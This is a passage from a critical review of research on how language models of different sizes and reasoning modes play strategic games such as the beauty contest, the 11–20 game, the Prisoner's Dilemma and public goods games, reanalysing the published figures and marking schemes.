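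A better way to imitate a varied population is to vary the players. When Teo pooled models with different settings, the relative spread rose from 0.109 to 0.179, close to the human 0.200. Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, did this more systematically with a single model, GPT-4.1. They told it that it had traits such as risk aversion or strategic sophistication, at levels from 1 to 5, and looked for the mixture of profiles that best matched human play in ten game roles. Without a profile, the model's choices clustered on one or two points. With three traits, the mixtures came close to the human distributions in most games. The beauty contest was the hardest to match, even though using five traits cut the distance from human play by 84%. The mixtures were fitted to the same human data they were scored on, so the match shows that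 GPT-4.1 can produce the variety, but not how to choose a mixture for a game without human data.

### Four sizes in one contest

In a smaller study of the same family, Vignesh Natarajkumar, Takayuki Ito and Rafik Hadfi (in *ToM4AI 2026*, workshop proceedings edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) tested instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They used a five-round beauty contest, with guesses from 0 to 200 and a target of half the average, and ran each experiment ten times.

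In one version, four copies of the same model played each other. The 1.5B and 3B models' guesses stayed in a narrow range and did not approach 0, even when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The 7B and 14B models started with lower guesses and reduced them from round to round, more quickly when reasoning step by step. This agrees with Teo's ordering of the 1.5B, 7B and 14B models but adds no evidence from another family. As in other repeated contests, a model can lower its guesses this way with only one step of reasoning per round.

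In the other version, models of all four sizes played against each other. Before guessing, each model predicted the group's average and described every player's goal and likely choice. Natarajkumar and colleagues' figures do not support their conclusion that the larger models tracked the average more accurately.

| Round | True average | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B | Last round's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
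| 1 | 106 | 150 | 100 | 100 | 100 | – |
| 2 | 70 | 100 | 40 | 100 | 100 | 106 |
| 3 | 38.75 | 100 | 50 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 4 | 26.5 | 38.75 | 35 | 50 | 50 | 38.75 |
| 5 | 19.25 | 26.5 | 35 | 40 | 25 | 26.5 |
| Average miss, rounds 2–5 | | 27.7 | 16.4 | 26.4 | 22.6 | 21.7 |

The 3B model made the best predictions and was the only one to do better than repeating the previous round's average. In each of the last two rounds, the 1.5B model predicted exactly the previous round's average. The round numbers suggest that the table comes from a single game, so the ranking could easily change with more data.

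The differences in how the models used their predictions are more convincing. The 1.5B model often chose a number above the average it had just predicted, although the target was half the average. The smaller models also described the other players as having vague aims such as staying safe, while the 7B and 14B models wrote that the others wanted to win too. Small models guessed better in mixed groups than among their own copies, and Natarajkumar and colleagues think this may be imitation.

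### A second family, and the same family again

Bin Tareaf tested four sizes of Qwen3 with their thinking mode off, and two sizes of Qwen 2.5. The distance in the table measures how far each model's requests in the 11–20 game were from those of Arad and Rubinstein's students. The public goods game had the same group size, endowment and returns as Teo's.

| | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
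|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from people, 11–20 game | 0.637 | 0.576 | 0.218 | 0.062 | 0.166 | 0.224 |
| Final public goods contribution | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0% | 48% | 79% |

Converting the first four distances back into requests seems to contradict Bin Tareaf's description of them as strategic depth improving with size. A model that always requested 12 would have a distance of 0.576, exactly that of the 8B model, and one that always requested 19 would have a distance of 0.224, close to that of Qwen3 14B. A distance as large as the 4B model's is possible only if most requests are 11 or 12. In the level-k scheme, 12 counts as eight steps of reasoning and 19 as one, so by that count the 14B model reasoned less deeply than the 8B model.

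The small models more likely picked a low number without working out why, as many of the students who requested low numbers did. The larger models played better, since a request of 12 would have earned less than 15 shekels on average against the students, compared with 20.2 for a request of 19. This improvement with size has little to do with the number of reasoning steps.

The improvement does not carry over to Qwen 2.5, where the 14B model behaved less like people than the 7B model. In the public goods game, the two studies found opposite effects of size for the same two models. Between 7B and 14B, final contributions rose from 48% to 79% of the endowment in Bin Tareaf's study and fell from 78% to 62% in Teo's. The studies used the same rules but different prompts. If a change of prompt can reverse the effect of doubling a model's size, testing one model family with one prompt provides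 little evidence about the effect of size in general.

### From 32 billion parameters to frontier models

These comparisons stop at 32 billion parameters and cover open models from 2024 and 2025 that answered with little or no visible reasoning. The strongest models of late 2026 are probably much larger, and they usually work through a problem before answering. Extending the trends to them is risky because, in the 22-model study and in Kader and Lee's experiments, training for reasoning was associated with larger gaps than any these comparisons show for size.

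Teo suggests that the ability to work backwards from the last round may appear above 32 billion parameters, since some frontier models do defect at the end. A simple threshold is unlikely, because frontier models differ from one another. In Affonso's repeated games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in round nine and never in round ten, while Claude Opus 4.6, also a frontier model at the time, still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten. A model with 32 billion parameters can also respond to the last round. In a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma where cooperating always paid more, Bin Tareaf found that Qwen3 32B always cooperated in rounds one to nine but defected in 32% of final rounds, as if it were playing the usual game.

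A small reasoning model can also beat a larger standard one. Bin Tareaf offered models a share of 100 points in a game where refusing earned a fixed 40, so the best policy was to refuse anything below 40. Only one of the twelve models did this reliably, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Qwen3 32B, more than four times its size, accepted offers of 33 and 37.

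## Telling, hiding and asking for beliefs about the opponent

A player facing a reasoning opponent must judge how deeply the opponent reasons, predict what an opponent of that depth will do, compute the best response, and then reason no further. A mistake at any of these four steps can lead to a bad move, and an experiment that records only the final choice does not show which step failed. In August 2026, Zhang and Sarkar published a test that separates the steps. In some trials they told the model the opponent's depth of reasoning, and in others they hid it and supplied a record of past moves. Most models found the right move when told the depth. Models that had to infer it scored close to zero in one game, probably in large part because of the marking scheme.

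### Games in which every depth has its own move

Zhang and Sarkar state a formal condition for when choices can reveal a player's depth. Start from the level-0 move a⁽⁰⁾ and let each a⁽ᵏ⁾ be the best response to a⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾. The game distinguishes depths up to K if

$$a^{(j)} \neq a^{(k)} \quad \text{for all } 0 \le j < k \le K$$

Most of the matrix games in the 22-model study fail this condition because levels 1 and 2 make the same move. A simple negotiation game also fails it. Two players divide ten items, and each receives what they claim if the claims are compatible. If a level-0 player claims six, a level-1 player claims the remaining four, and a level-2 player claims the six that level 1 left. Levels 0 and 2 make the same claim, so an observer can't tell them apart.

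Zhang and Sarkar therefore adapted three known games and built a new one, Ring 11–20.

| Game | Choices | Payoff | Moves from level 0 upwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | 50 to 70 | the request, plus 24 for asking exactly 2 less than the opponent, or 8 for 1 less | 70, 68, 66 … 50 |
| All-pay auction | 0 to 10 | both pay their bids; the higher bid wins 12, and a tie gives each 6 | 0, 1, 2 … 10 |
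| Nash Demand | 1 to 20 | the demand, if the two total 20 or less; otherwise 80% of the demand for the lower player and nothing for the other | 20, 19, 18 … 11, 9 |
| Ring 11–20 | 1 to 20 | the number, plus 10 for being exactly 3 below the left neighbour, plus 3 for being exactly 7 above the right neighbour | 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13 |

In the first three games, a model could find the level-8 move without recursion by working out the first step and repeating it eight times. The ring, in which five players sit in a circle, blocks this shortcut. If both neighbours choose 11, undercutting them with 8 earns 18, choosing 20 earns 20, and choosing 18 earns 21 with the smaller bonus. The sequence therefore jumps from 11 to 18, while a model that kept subtracting 3 would answer 8. At level 10 the sequence returns to 20, the level-0 move, so Zhang and Sarkar excluded the deepest ring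 trials from the scores.

### When the model knows the opponent's level

In every game, each of the four models, all current in mid-2026, played 20 trials against opponents at each level from 0 to 9. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the model chose exactly the right move.

| | Modified 11–20 | All-pay auction | Nash Demand | Ring 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91.0 | 92.5 | 83.5 | 86.0 |
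| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 89.5 | 91.0 | 86.5 | 86.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.5 | 87.5 | 88.0 | 71.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0 | 54.0 | 49.0 | 41.1 |

These depths are much greater than people show in the laboratory, and the ring results are hard to explain by pattern-matching. Gemma struggled only when the right answer required nine or ten steps.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a different kind of mistake. Its move was within one level of the right one in 91–100% of trials. Zhang and Sarkar checked every step in the sequences of moves that the models wrote out, and found that Sonnet calculated each best response correctly but stopped one step too early.

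It is doubtful that Sonnet's shortfall reflects a limit on depth. For opponents at levels 0 to 3, the prompt described the opponent's thinking in words. From level 4 on, it gave the opponent's level as a number ("Your opponent is Level 4") and defined the levels. The shortfall begins exactly where the wording changes, and Zhang and Sarkar acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effect of the wording from a limit on depth. Sonnet may have read "Level 5" as the level to play instead of the level to beat, which would put it one step short every time. Using the numbered wording for opponents at levels 0 to 3 as well would settle this. The models may also not be directly comparable, because Zhang and Sarkar requested a reasoning mode for Gemma and Qwen but left Sonnet and DeepSeek on the provider's default setting.

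### When the model sees only past moves

In the other trials, the prompt said nothing about the opponent's thinking. The model could call a tool that returned 30 moves from the opponent's earlier games. For opponents at level 1 or above, a program drew these moves by quantal response to the move one level down:

$$P(s) \propto \exp\!\left(\lambda\,\frac{u(s) - u_{\min}}{u_{\max} - u_{\min}}\right)$$

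Here u(s) is the payoff of move s against the expected opponent, and the fraction rescales payoffs to run from 0 to 1. With precision λ at 1 or 3, the moves were so random that accuracy fell and the models' stated beliefs no longer matched their actions. At λ = 10, the most common move usually revealed the opponent's level. The first column of the table below is a benchmark calculated from the formula. It shows how often a player who knew the exact probabilities and always chose the move with the highest average payoff would have been marked "correct".

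| Correct answers at λ = 10 (%) | Payoff-maximiser | Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen 3.6 | Gemma 4 | DeepSeek v4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | 80 | 81.0 | 90.5 | 90.0 | 80.5 |
| Ring 11–20 | 44 | 61.1 | 64.4 | 65.6 | 55.0 |
| All-pay auction | 10 | 14.0 | 10.0 | 14.0 | 18.0 |
| Nash Demand | 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Zhang and Sarkar conclude that accuracy falls sharply and unevenly when models must infer the opponent's level from past play. But a perfect player would show nearly the same unevenness, because the marking scheme accepts only the best response to the opponent's single most likely move, though the opponent plays a range of moves.

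The problem is clearest in Nash Demand. A level-1 opponent expects a demand of 20, so its best reply is 19. But 18 and 17 are almost as good, so under the formula it demands 19 with probability 41%, 18 with 24%, 17 with 14% and 16 with 8%. The marking scheme treats 18 as the model's correct demand. That undercuts only an opponent who demands 19, so the model gets 14.4 about 41% of the time and almost nothing otherwise. A demand of 15 undercuts everything from 16 up and gets 12 about 88% of the time.

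| Demand against a level-1 opponent | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average earnings | 10.4 | 10.5 | 10.2 | 8.9 | 5.9 | 0.0 |

The "correct" demand therefore earns little more than half as much as the best one. The all-pay auction has the same defect in a milder form. Against a level-1 opponent, a bid of 3 earns 8.1 on average and the "correct" bid of 2 earns 7.4. A payoff-maximiser would nearly always bid one more than the "correct" amount, and so would be within one level of the "correct" answer 90% of the time. The four models were within one level in 78–90% of trials, so it is plausible that they were allowing for noise.

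Both ends of the scale also have problems. A level-0 opponent's history consists of random moves, but the marking scheme counts the response to a fixed move as correct. In Nash Demand, that response is a demand of 19, which averages 1.7 against random play, while a demand of 10 averages 9. At the other end of the scale, in the modified 11–20 game, the models were supposed to request 50 but requested 70 in 64 of 80 trials. Zhang and Sarkar describe this as falling back to the level-0 move, but requesting 70 guarantees a payment of 70, while requesting 50 would have averaged only 68.3.

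The appendix does not address this problem and mentions a mismatch only for level-0 opponents. It uses average payoffs to check whether a move fits the belief a model stated, but not to decide which move is correct. The low scores in Nash Demand and the all-pay auction are therefore not evidence that the models misjudged their opponents. They don't prove good play either, because the published tables do not show which demands the models made instead. In the ring, all four models scored higher than a payoff-maximiser would have, which suggests that they often responded to the most common move and overlooked the other moves.

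### Does it help to reason about what the opponent expects?

In the same trials, Zhang and Sarkar counted how often a model's chain of thought described the opponent as thinking about the model's own choice. They report that accuracy was higher in trials where it did, and that models that reasoned this way more often performed better. The last column combines their figures into an overall accuracy.

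| | Trials with such reasoning | Accuracy with it | Accuracy without it | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 40% | 19% | 21% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 28% | 30% | 12% | 17% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39% | 21% | 16% | 18% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 66% | 21% | 10% | 18% |

The first finding holds within each model. The second is wrong on these figures, since Sonnet reasoned this way least and had the highest overall accuracy. The first may not mean that the reasoning helped, because accuracy at λ = 10 ranged from about 1% to 90% depending on the game. If models thought about the opponent's expectations more often in the modified 11–20 game than in Nash Demand, the gap would appear even if the reasoning didn't help. A breakdown by game would show whether it did. The released code labels this kind of reasoning "spurious_recursion", because nothing in the prompt said that the opponent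 was reasoning about anyone.

### Deep play and strategic play

*LLMs as Strategic Agents* (Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli, 2025) defines strategic thinking as forming a belief about the other player, evaluating one's options in light of it, and choosing accordingly. Under this definition, a choice that implies deep reasoning, or that matches the Nash equilibrium, is evidence of strategic thinking only if the player had reason to expect an opponent against whom it would work well. In the guessing game, for example, someone who names 0 against beginners has reasoned deeply but will lose. The study tested eight models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode.

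When told how deeply the opponent reasoned, most models could respond correctly at considerable depth, and the reasoning models did clearly better. This agrees with Zhang and Sarkar's results a year later. The guessing game was the hardest of the three games because of its arithmetic. Its range ran from 1,250 to 8,761 and its target was nine-tenths of the average, so each step required an awkward multiplication. Accepting answers within 10% of the right one instead of 5% often raised the scores considerably.

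With no information about the opponent's depth, most of the models stopped at three or four steps although they could go further. The exceptions were o3-mini, which stopped at nine, and the small Mistral model, which stopped at one. Claude 3.7 with thinking reasoned past its eventual answer and then returned to it in 37% of its runs, and o3 did so in 21%. In one such run, Claude reasoned down to 3,285 but submitted 3,650 on the grounds that most players would stop earlier. This suggests that a moderate guess can come from a model that has followed the deeper argument and decided against it, and the guess alone doesn't show whether that happened.

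They then varied the opponent in an eleven-player game with a target of two-thirds of the average. The table shows the average number of steps after which the final answer first appeared, capped at 10. A value of 10 means the model went straight to the equilibrium of 0.

| Opponent | o3 | Claude 3.7 (thinking) | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.7 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 5.3 |
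| A language model | 9.6 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 10 |
| An expert | 10 | 7.9 | 10 | 6.0 | 10 |
| Itself | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The prompts differed only in the opponent, so the opponent's identity must have changed the answers. Between two and three steps of reasoning is a sensible depth against most of the human groups described earlier, but the models went too far against experts. Even among game theorists the winning number was about 11, so a guess of 0 would have lost to almost any modest positive number. The models adjusted in the right direction but apparently treated experts as equilibrium players, which real experts are not.

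The models had a different problem in the 11–20 game, because its equilibrium requires random choice. Several models identified the equilibrium and the need to randomise, but still made the same one or two requests almost every time. For example, o3-mini reasoned that every request from 15 to 20 earns 20 on average in equilibrium, then chose 15 as the natural option. Raising the temperature from 0.25 to 0.75 made little difference.

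The third game was a six-by-six matrix without a story, designed to rule out memorised answers. If a level-0 player chooses at random, the row player's best moves at levels 1 to 6 are rows C, B, D, E, F and A. These are all different, so the matrix meets Zhang and Sarkar's condition for the first six levels. But in each cell, both players receive the same payoff, so neither has any reason to outwit the other. The highest payoff, 96, is in row A, so a model that just picks the row with the biggest number will make the same choice as a level-6 reasoner.

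### Using a correct belief and forming one

In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) directly tested how language models form beliefs from evidence. In their game of hide-and-seek, each player chooses one of two actions. The seeker wins a point if the choices match, and the hider wins a point if they differ. The opponents were programs that learn from the other player's moves, so the researchers always knew what the opponent believed and how likely it was to choose each action.

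GPT-5.4 used information about the opponent's beliefs well but was poor at inferring those beliefs itself. When told the opponent's current belief, it chose the best action in 96% of 54 decisions, up from 67% without that information. When given the rules by which the opponent updated its beliefs, it also computed the right action probability, to within a thousandth, at 96% of the points. These tests covered only six matches each, though the rise from 67% to 96% is large. When GPT-5.4 had to infer the opponent's belief from the record of play, over 24 matches, its estimates were further from the truth than a constant guess of one-half. Asking it to write down the belief before forecasting the next move brought no reliable improvement.

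In the same game, a larger version of Qwen 2.5 did worse than a smaller one. In matches of 50 rounds against the most sophisticated opponent in that comparison, the 3-billion-parameter version averaged −4.9 points as seeker and −11.1 as hider, while the 72-billion-parameter version averaged −13.0 and −16.1. A player who chose at random would have averaged zero, so both models were predictable enough for the program to exploit.

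Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, place the weakness at a later step, where the model turns its beliefs into actions. They studied Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in repeated matrix games, a version of poker and a party game with a hidden impostor. They trained linear probes, which are simple statistical models, to recover facts such as the opponent's strategy or hidden card from the model's internal activity just before it chose. In four of five tasks, the probes were more accurate than the model's own answers when asked. Acting optimally on the probes' readings would have improved the model's payoff in about 95% of games.

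That figure does not show that the models held accurate beliefs and ignored them. The researchers trained each probe on the correct answers, so it can find information the model never uses. As a partial check, they trained the same kind of probe on the raw record of play. This second probe did nearly as well as the first at recovering the opponent's strategy, which is close to a simple count of past moves, but stayed near chance on harder quantities such as the equilibrium. Writing the decoded beliefs into the prompt did not consistently raise the models' earnings, so the models also had trouble computing best responses.

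Zhang and Sarkar's models, by contrast, computed best responses almost without error, but the answer formats differed in an important way. Zhang and Sarkar asked for all the reasoning before the answer. In the matrix games, Sobotka and colleagues asked for only a single letter, and found that some models favoured one letter over the other whatever the payoffs. Standard models in the 22-model study, which also had to answer at once, had similar trouble.

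### Making a model reason recursively

If a model does not anticipate others unprompted, a program can force it to. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *K-Level Reasoning*, did this with GPT-4. At K = 2, the program opens a fresh conversation for each opponent, shows GPT-4 that opponent's past moves and asks what they will do next. It passes the predictions to a final conversation, which chooses the player's own move. At K = 3, each prediction about an opponent first requires predictions of what that opponent expects from everyone else. In a game with five players, the algorithm as written makes 5 calls to the model for one move at K = 2 and 21 at K = 3. (K = 1 involves no anticipation, so K = 2 corresponds to a single step of reasoning about others.)

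They tested the method in a ten-round guessing game with five players and a target of 0.8 of the average guess. Against seven kinds of opponent, all played by GPT-4 with different prompts, the method won 65% of rounds at K = 2. GPT-4 with an ordinary prompt won 16%. A prompt that told GPT-4 to predict the opponents' moves before choosing, all in one conversation, won 40%, so using separate conversations helped more than just telling GPT-4 to think about its opponents. The method used about 125,000 tokens per game, compared with 15,000 for the ordinary prompt.

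Adding a third level of reasoning made little difference. When K went from 2 to 3, the win rate fell from 82% to 77% against GPT-4 with the ordinary prompt and rose from 52% to 60% against opponents using K = 2. Zhang and colleagues infer that it is best to be one step ahead of the opponent and that two steps ahead is overthinking. This agrees with level-k theory, but each comparison used ten games, so both differences could be due to chance.

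They also claim that the method brings GPT-4 up to human depth. At K = 3 its average first guess was 32.79, which they convert to 1.89 steps, compared with 1.91 for newspaper readers. But those readers played with a target of two-thirds, and Kader and Lee's results for GPT-4 showed that depth does not carry over easily from one target to another. The conversion also ignores the player's own effect on the average, which matters in a group of five. If the other four players name 50, a player hits the target exactly by naming 38.1, and one further step gives 29.0. By that count, GPT-4's average of 38.42 at K = 2 is almost exactly one step, and its average at K = 3 is about one and a half.

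The same method helped weaker models less, because it depends on how well the model predicts its opponents. Against simple scripted opponents, it raised the average win rate from 13% to 18% for Llama 2 7B, from 18% to 35% for GPT-3.5 and from 26% to 65% for GPT-4. But when both faced GPT-4 opponents, GPT-3.5 with the method won more rounds than GPT-4 without it (29% against 18%), so in this game using the method helped more than using the stronger model. The gain also depended on the opponents being predictable. When the scripted players repeated the previous round's target exactly, GPT-4 won 75% of rounds with the method and 1% without. When they added random noise to the target, GPT-4 won only 18% with the method, no more than with several simpler prompts.

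Two of the other tests show less about depth of reasoning than they appear to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two GPT-4 players at K = 1 both cooperated in all ten games, and two at K = 3 both defected in all ten. Defection is the better choice whatever the opponent does, so predicting the opponent's move should not change the decision. More likely, including a prediction led GPT-4 to compare the payoffs. The method also won 59% of negotiations, but Zhang and Sarkar give an example from a simplified version of that game in which levels 0 and 2 make the same claim, so the wins may not reflect deeper reasoning.

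Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Game of Thoughts*, handed even more of the work to a program. Their model, Llama 2 70B, only suggests moves. The program simulates games to find out which suggestions score well against the current opponent, and builds the next level from the winners. They presented three versions at AAMAS, a conference on multi-agent systems, which differ in the opponent that each new level has to beat:

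- the previous level alone, as in the level-k model
- an equal mixture of all earlier levels, similar to a cognitive hierarchy
- a Nash equilibrium among the moves suggested so far, which the program computes

Their main example was Colonel Blotto, in which each player divides troops among battlefields and whoever wins more battlefields wins the game. Llama 2 on its own favoured 13 of the 45 possible divisions, and 12 of those were easy to beat. The two it chose most often left two battlefields empty. When they asked it to reply to its own earlier suggestion, it succeeded 2% of the time. A model that weak at finding a best response gains nothing from further recursion, because each level builds on the errors of the last.

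With the program choosing among the suggestions, all three versions did at least as well as the unaided model in Blotto. In the first version, each level beat the one before it but could lose to the one two below it, and the strategies repeated every three rounds. An opponent who knew this version's strategy could win every time. Against the second and third versions, such an opponent would have gained only 0.22 and 0.27 points per game, with a win worth 1. One more step of reasoning helps only against an opponent exactly one step behind, and a mixture of earlier levels is much harder to exploit.

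The reported results for the 11–20 game are puzzling. After two rounds, all three versions supposedly reached a stable strategy that nobody could exploit, although the game has no equilibrium in fixed requests and its best responses form a cycle.

These algorithms are useful for getting good moves out of a weak model, but they are a poor test of its reasoning, because a program does the evaluation. Kempinski and colleagues prove that an idealised form of the third version always reaches the equilibrium, provided the model has some chance of suggesting every possible move, a condition that a random number generator also meets.

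### What a match between reasoning and move can prove

When the prompt stated the opponent's level, all four of Zhang and Sarkar's models made moves that matched their stated beliefs at nearly every depth. For example, a model that wrote that the opponent would request 60 requested 58. The models therefore did not write a long chain of reasoning and then act on a shorter one, nor did they miscalculate the last step. This also supports the diagnosis that Sonnet made errors because its chains of reasoning ended too early.

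The match between beliefs and moves is probably somewhat worse than it looks, because Zhang and Sarkar could compare them only where both corresponded to a definite level, and they note that confused answers drop out more often. A single model, Claude Opus 4.8, extracted all the beliefs, though it had no access to the move or the right answer.

Some agreement between actions and stated beliefs also arises by chance, and how much depends on the game. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) calculates this for five games with hidden information. A random move is a best response to the stated belief 50% of the time in a simple form of poker but only 12% of the time in Liar's Dice. In situations where the model's action responded to the state of the game, agreement was 19 percentage points above chance for a Qwen model, 17 points above for a Mistral model and slightly below chance for OLMo. Chance agreement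 is much less of a problem in Zhang and Sarkar's games, because they offer 11 to 21 choices and usually have one best response.

A match between a model's belief about its opponent and its move is informative only if different beliefs call for different moves. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) reports that identifying the opponent correctly was associated with better moves mainly where cooperation was the best response. Where defection was best, misidentifying the opponent did little harm, because the model already leaned towards defecting when it was unsure. In such a game, a match would be weak evidence that the belief affected the move.

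Good play also doesn't guarantee accurate beliefs about the opponent. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on examples of good hide-and-seek moves, which raised its score as seeker from −13.5 to +2.3 points per match against a type of opponent it had trained on. A second version, which was also trained to write out its strategy and predictions, played better too. But in a test on six recorded matches, that version's reports of what the opponent believed were still less accurate than always making the same guess.

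A match between a model's written reasoning and its move does not show that the reasoning produced the move. The model could choose 58 first and then write reasoning that leads to it, or take both from a learned pattern, and the text would look the same. The experiments that changed the opponent's level or identity do show that information about the opponent alters the move. To find out whether the written steps carry that influence, researchers have to alter the steps and see whether the move changes. Xie and colleagues did something close to this with a model they had trained to reason recursively, replacing the true beliefs placed before its answer with shuffled ones. Some of its moves changed, but its forecasts of the opponent did not become clearly worse.

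## Social dilemmas and repeated games

In most of the experiments so far, a good choice was one that earned the player as much as possible against a given opponent. In a social dilemma, that choice lowers the group's total earnings, so "playing better" can mean earning more for oneself, earning more for the group, choosing closer to the equilibrium, or choosing more like people do. The main studies of language models in these games use different measures, which is one reason they reach different conclusions about whether more capable models play better.

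### One round of a public goods game

Take the public goods game that Teo used, in which four players have 20 tokens each and every token in the common fund pays 0.4 tokens to each of them. A player who contributes c tokens ends up with

$$20 - c + 0.4 \times (\text{total contributions})$$

A player who contributes a token gets back 0.4, a loss of 0.6 whatever the others do. Contributing nothing is therefore the dominant strategy, and if everyone follows it, each player keeps 20 tokens. But each contributed token returns 1.6 to the group as a whole. If all four players contribute everything, the fund holds 80 tokens and each player gets 0.4 × 80 = 32.

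People's contributions fall in between. Affonso cites a meta-analysis in which contributions to games of this kind averaged 37.7% of the endowment, or about 7.5 tokens out of 20. The table shows a fourth player's options when the other three each contribute 7.5 tokens.

| Fourth player contributes | Own payoff | Payoff of all four together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 93.5 |
| 7.5 | 24.5 | 98 |
| 20 | 17 | 105.5 |

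The best contribution depends on the measure. Contributing nothing earns the player the most and is the equilibrium choice, contributing everything earns the group the most, and contributing 7.5 is closest to how people play.

### Own and joint points in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

Repetition makes the choice harder, because what a player does now can change what the other player does later. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had five models from 2022 and 2023 play each other for ten rounds in each of 144 kinds of two-by-two game. They told the models the number of rounds and limited each answer to a single token.

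The researchers divided each model's points by the most it could have earned if both players had made the choices best for that model. This score counts only the model's own payoff, so in a Prisoner's Dilemma a model gets a perfect score only if it defects in every round against someone who cooperates in every round. Scores in the Prisoner's Dilemma family ranged from 0.73 for Llama 2 70B to 0.87 for GPT-4, and larger models generally scored higher.

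Akata and colleagues used a version of the prisoner's dilemma that pays 8 each for mutual cooperation, 5 each for mutual defection, and 10 and 0 when only one player defects. They added three simple programs as opponents, one of which defects in the first round and cooperates ever after. GPT-4 cooperated with it once, then defected nine times, and finished with 90 points to the program's 10. If GPT-4 had cooperated in every round, it would have scored 72 and the program 82, so its defections earned it 18 more points but lowered the combined score by 54.

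Akata and colleagues write that GPT-4 generally played better than all other agents in this game, but their published scores give a different order. The table totals each model's scores over eight matches, one against each model (including itself) and each program.

| | Own points | Opponents' points | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that always defects | 640 | 160 | 800 |
| Claude 2 | 631 | 216 | 847 |
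| GPT-4 | 581 | 476 | 1,057 |
| text-davinci-003 | 506 | 426 | 932 |
| Llama 2, text-davinci-002 (each) | 408 | 698 | 1,106 |

Claude 2 scores more points for itself than GPT-4 does, and a program that ignores its opponent outscores both. The ranking nearly reverses when both players' points are added together. GPT-4 scored less than Claude 2 because it kept cooperating with opponents who always cooperated, which earned it 80 points when steady defection would have earned 100. Akata and colleagues call GPT-4 "unforgiving and selfish". "Unforgiving" is accurate, but a selfish player would have defected against those opponents.

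The top joint score probably does not reflect generosity. Llama 2 and text-davinci-002 never defected against anyone, but they also chose the same option in every round of the other game that Akata and colleagues examined closely. Six smaller open models, which the researchers dropped, picked whichever option came first more than 95% of the time. Such a habit would look like perfect cooperation if the favoured option were the cooperative one.

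### Taking turns

The other game was the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to choose the same option but prefer different ones. If they choose the same option, the player who prefers it gets 10 points and the other gets 7; otherwise, neither gets any. People often settle into taking turns. Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a program that alternates, but GPT-4 chose its preferred option every time, so it matched the program in half the rounds and scored 50 points. Both would have scored 85 if GPT-4 had followed the alternation.

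This was GPT-4's clearest failure in the study, because it gave up its own points as well as the program's and did not play like people either. GPT-4 did recognise the alternating pattern. When the researchers asked it to predict the program's next move, it was correct from the fifth round on. When they made it predict before each choice, it matched the program in 80% of rounds. Sobotka and colleagues later found a similar gap between the information about an opponent in a model's internal activity and the model's actions.

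Akata and colleagues also had 195 participants play both games against GPT-4, with or without the prediction step. In the Battle of the Sexes, participants coordinated more often and scored higher when GPT-4 used the prediction step. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, joint cooperation rose slightly and scores did not change. Since GPT-4 had to answer in one token, these results provide little evidence about models that reason before answering.

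### Do reasoning models contribute less?

Two studies from 2025 report that models trained to reason cooperate less. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared a standard and a reasoning version from each of four companies. In its public goods game, four players each keep or contribute 100 points, and the fund doubles before the players share it. In its Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players keeps 100 points or gives them to the other, who receives 200. Both games had a single round, and each model answered 100 times. The table gives the percentage of cooperative answers.

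| | Prisoner's Dilemma, standard | Prisoner's Dilemma, reasoning | Public goods, standard | Public goods, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95 | 16 | 96 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96 | 3 | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 100 | 96 | 99 | 93 |

The reasoning version cooperated less in every pair, but the size of the drop varied greatly. DeepSeek-V3, a standard model, already defected most of the time, and Claude still cooperated almost always after reasoning.

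Li and Shirado then had groups of four play ten rounds, testing every mix of GPT-4o and o1. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740. (These figures appear to be the group's gain over what it would have had if every player had kept everything, which can be at most 4,000.) In mixed groups, o1 players earned more than GPT-4o players by free-riding on their contributions, but groups with more o1 players earned less overall.

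*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025) describes a longer game played by seven copies of one model. In each of 15 rounds, every copy chose between a group whose members could reward or fine each other and a group without sanctions. It then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to the group's fund, which was multiplied by 1.6. Each player also got 20 tokens for the sanctioning stage, so the payoff per round is 40 tokens if nobody contributes or fines anyone, and 52 if everybody contributes everything.

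| | Average contribution | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| People, in a similar experiment from 2006 | 18.3 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 45.7 |
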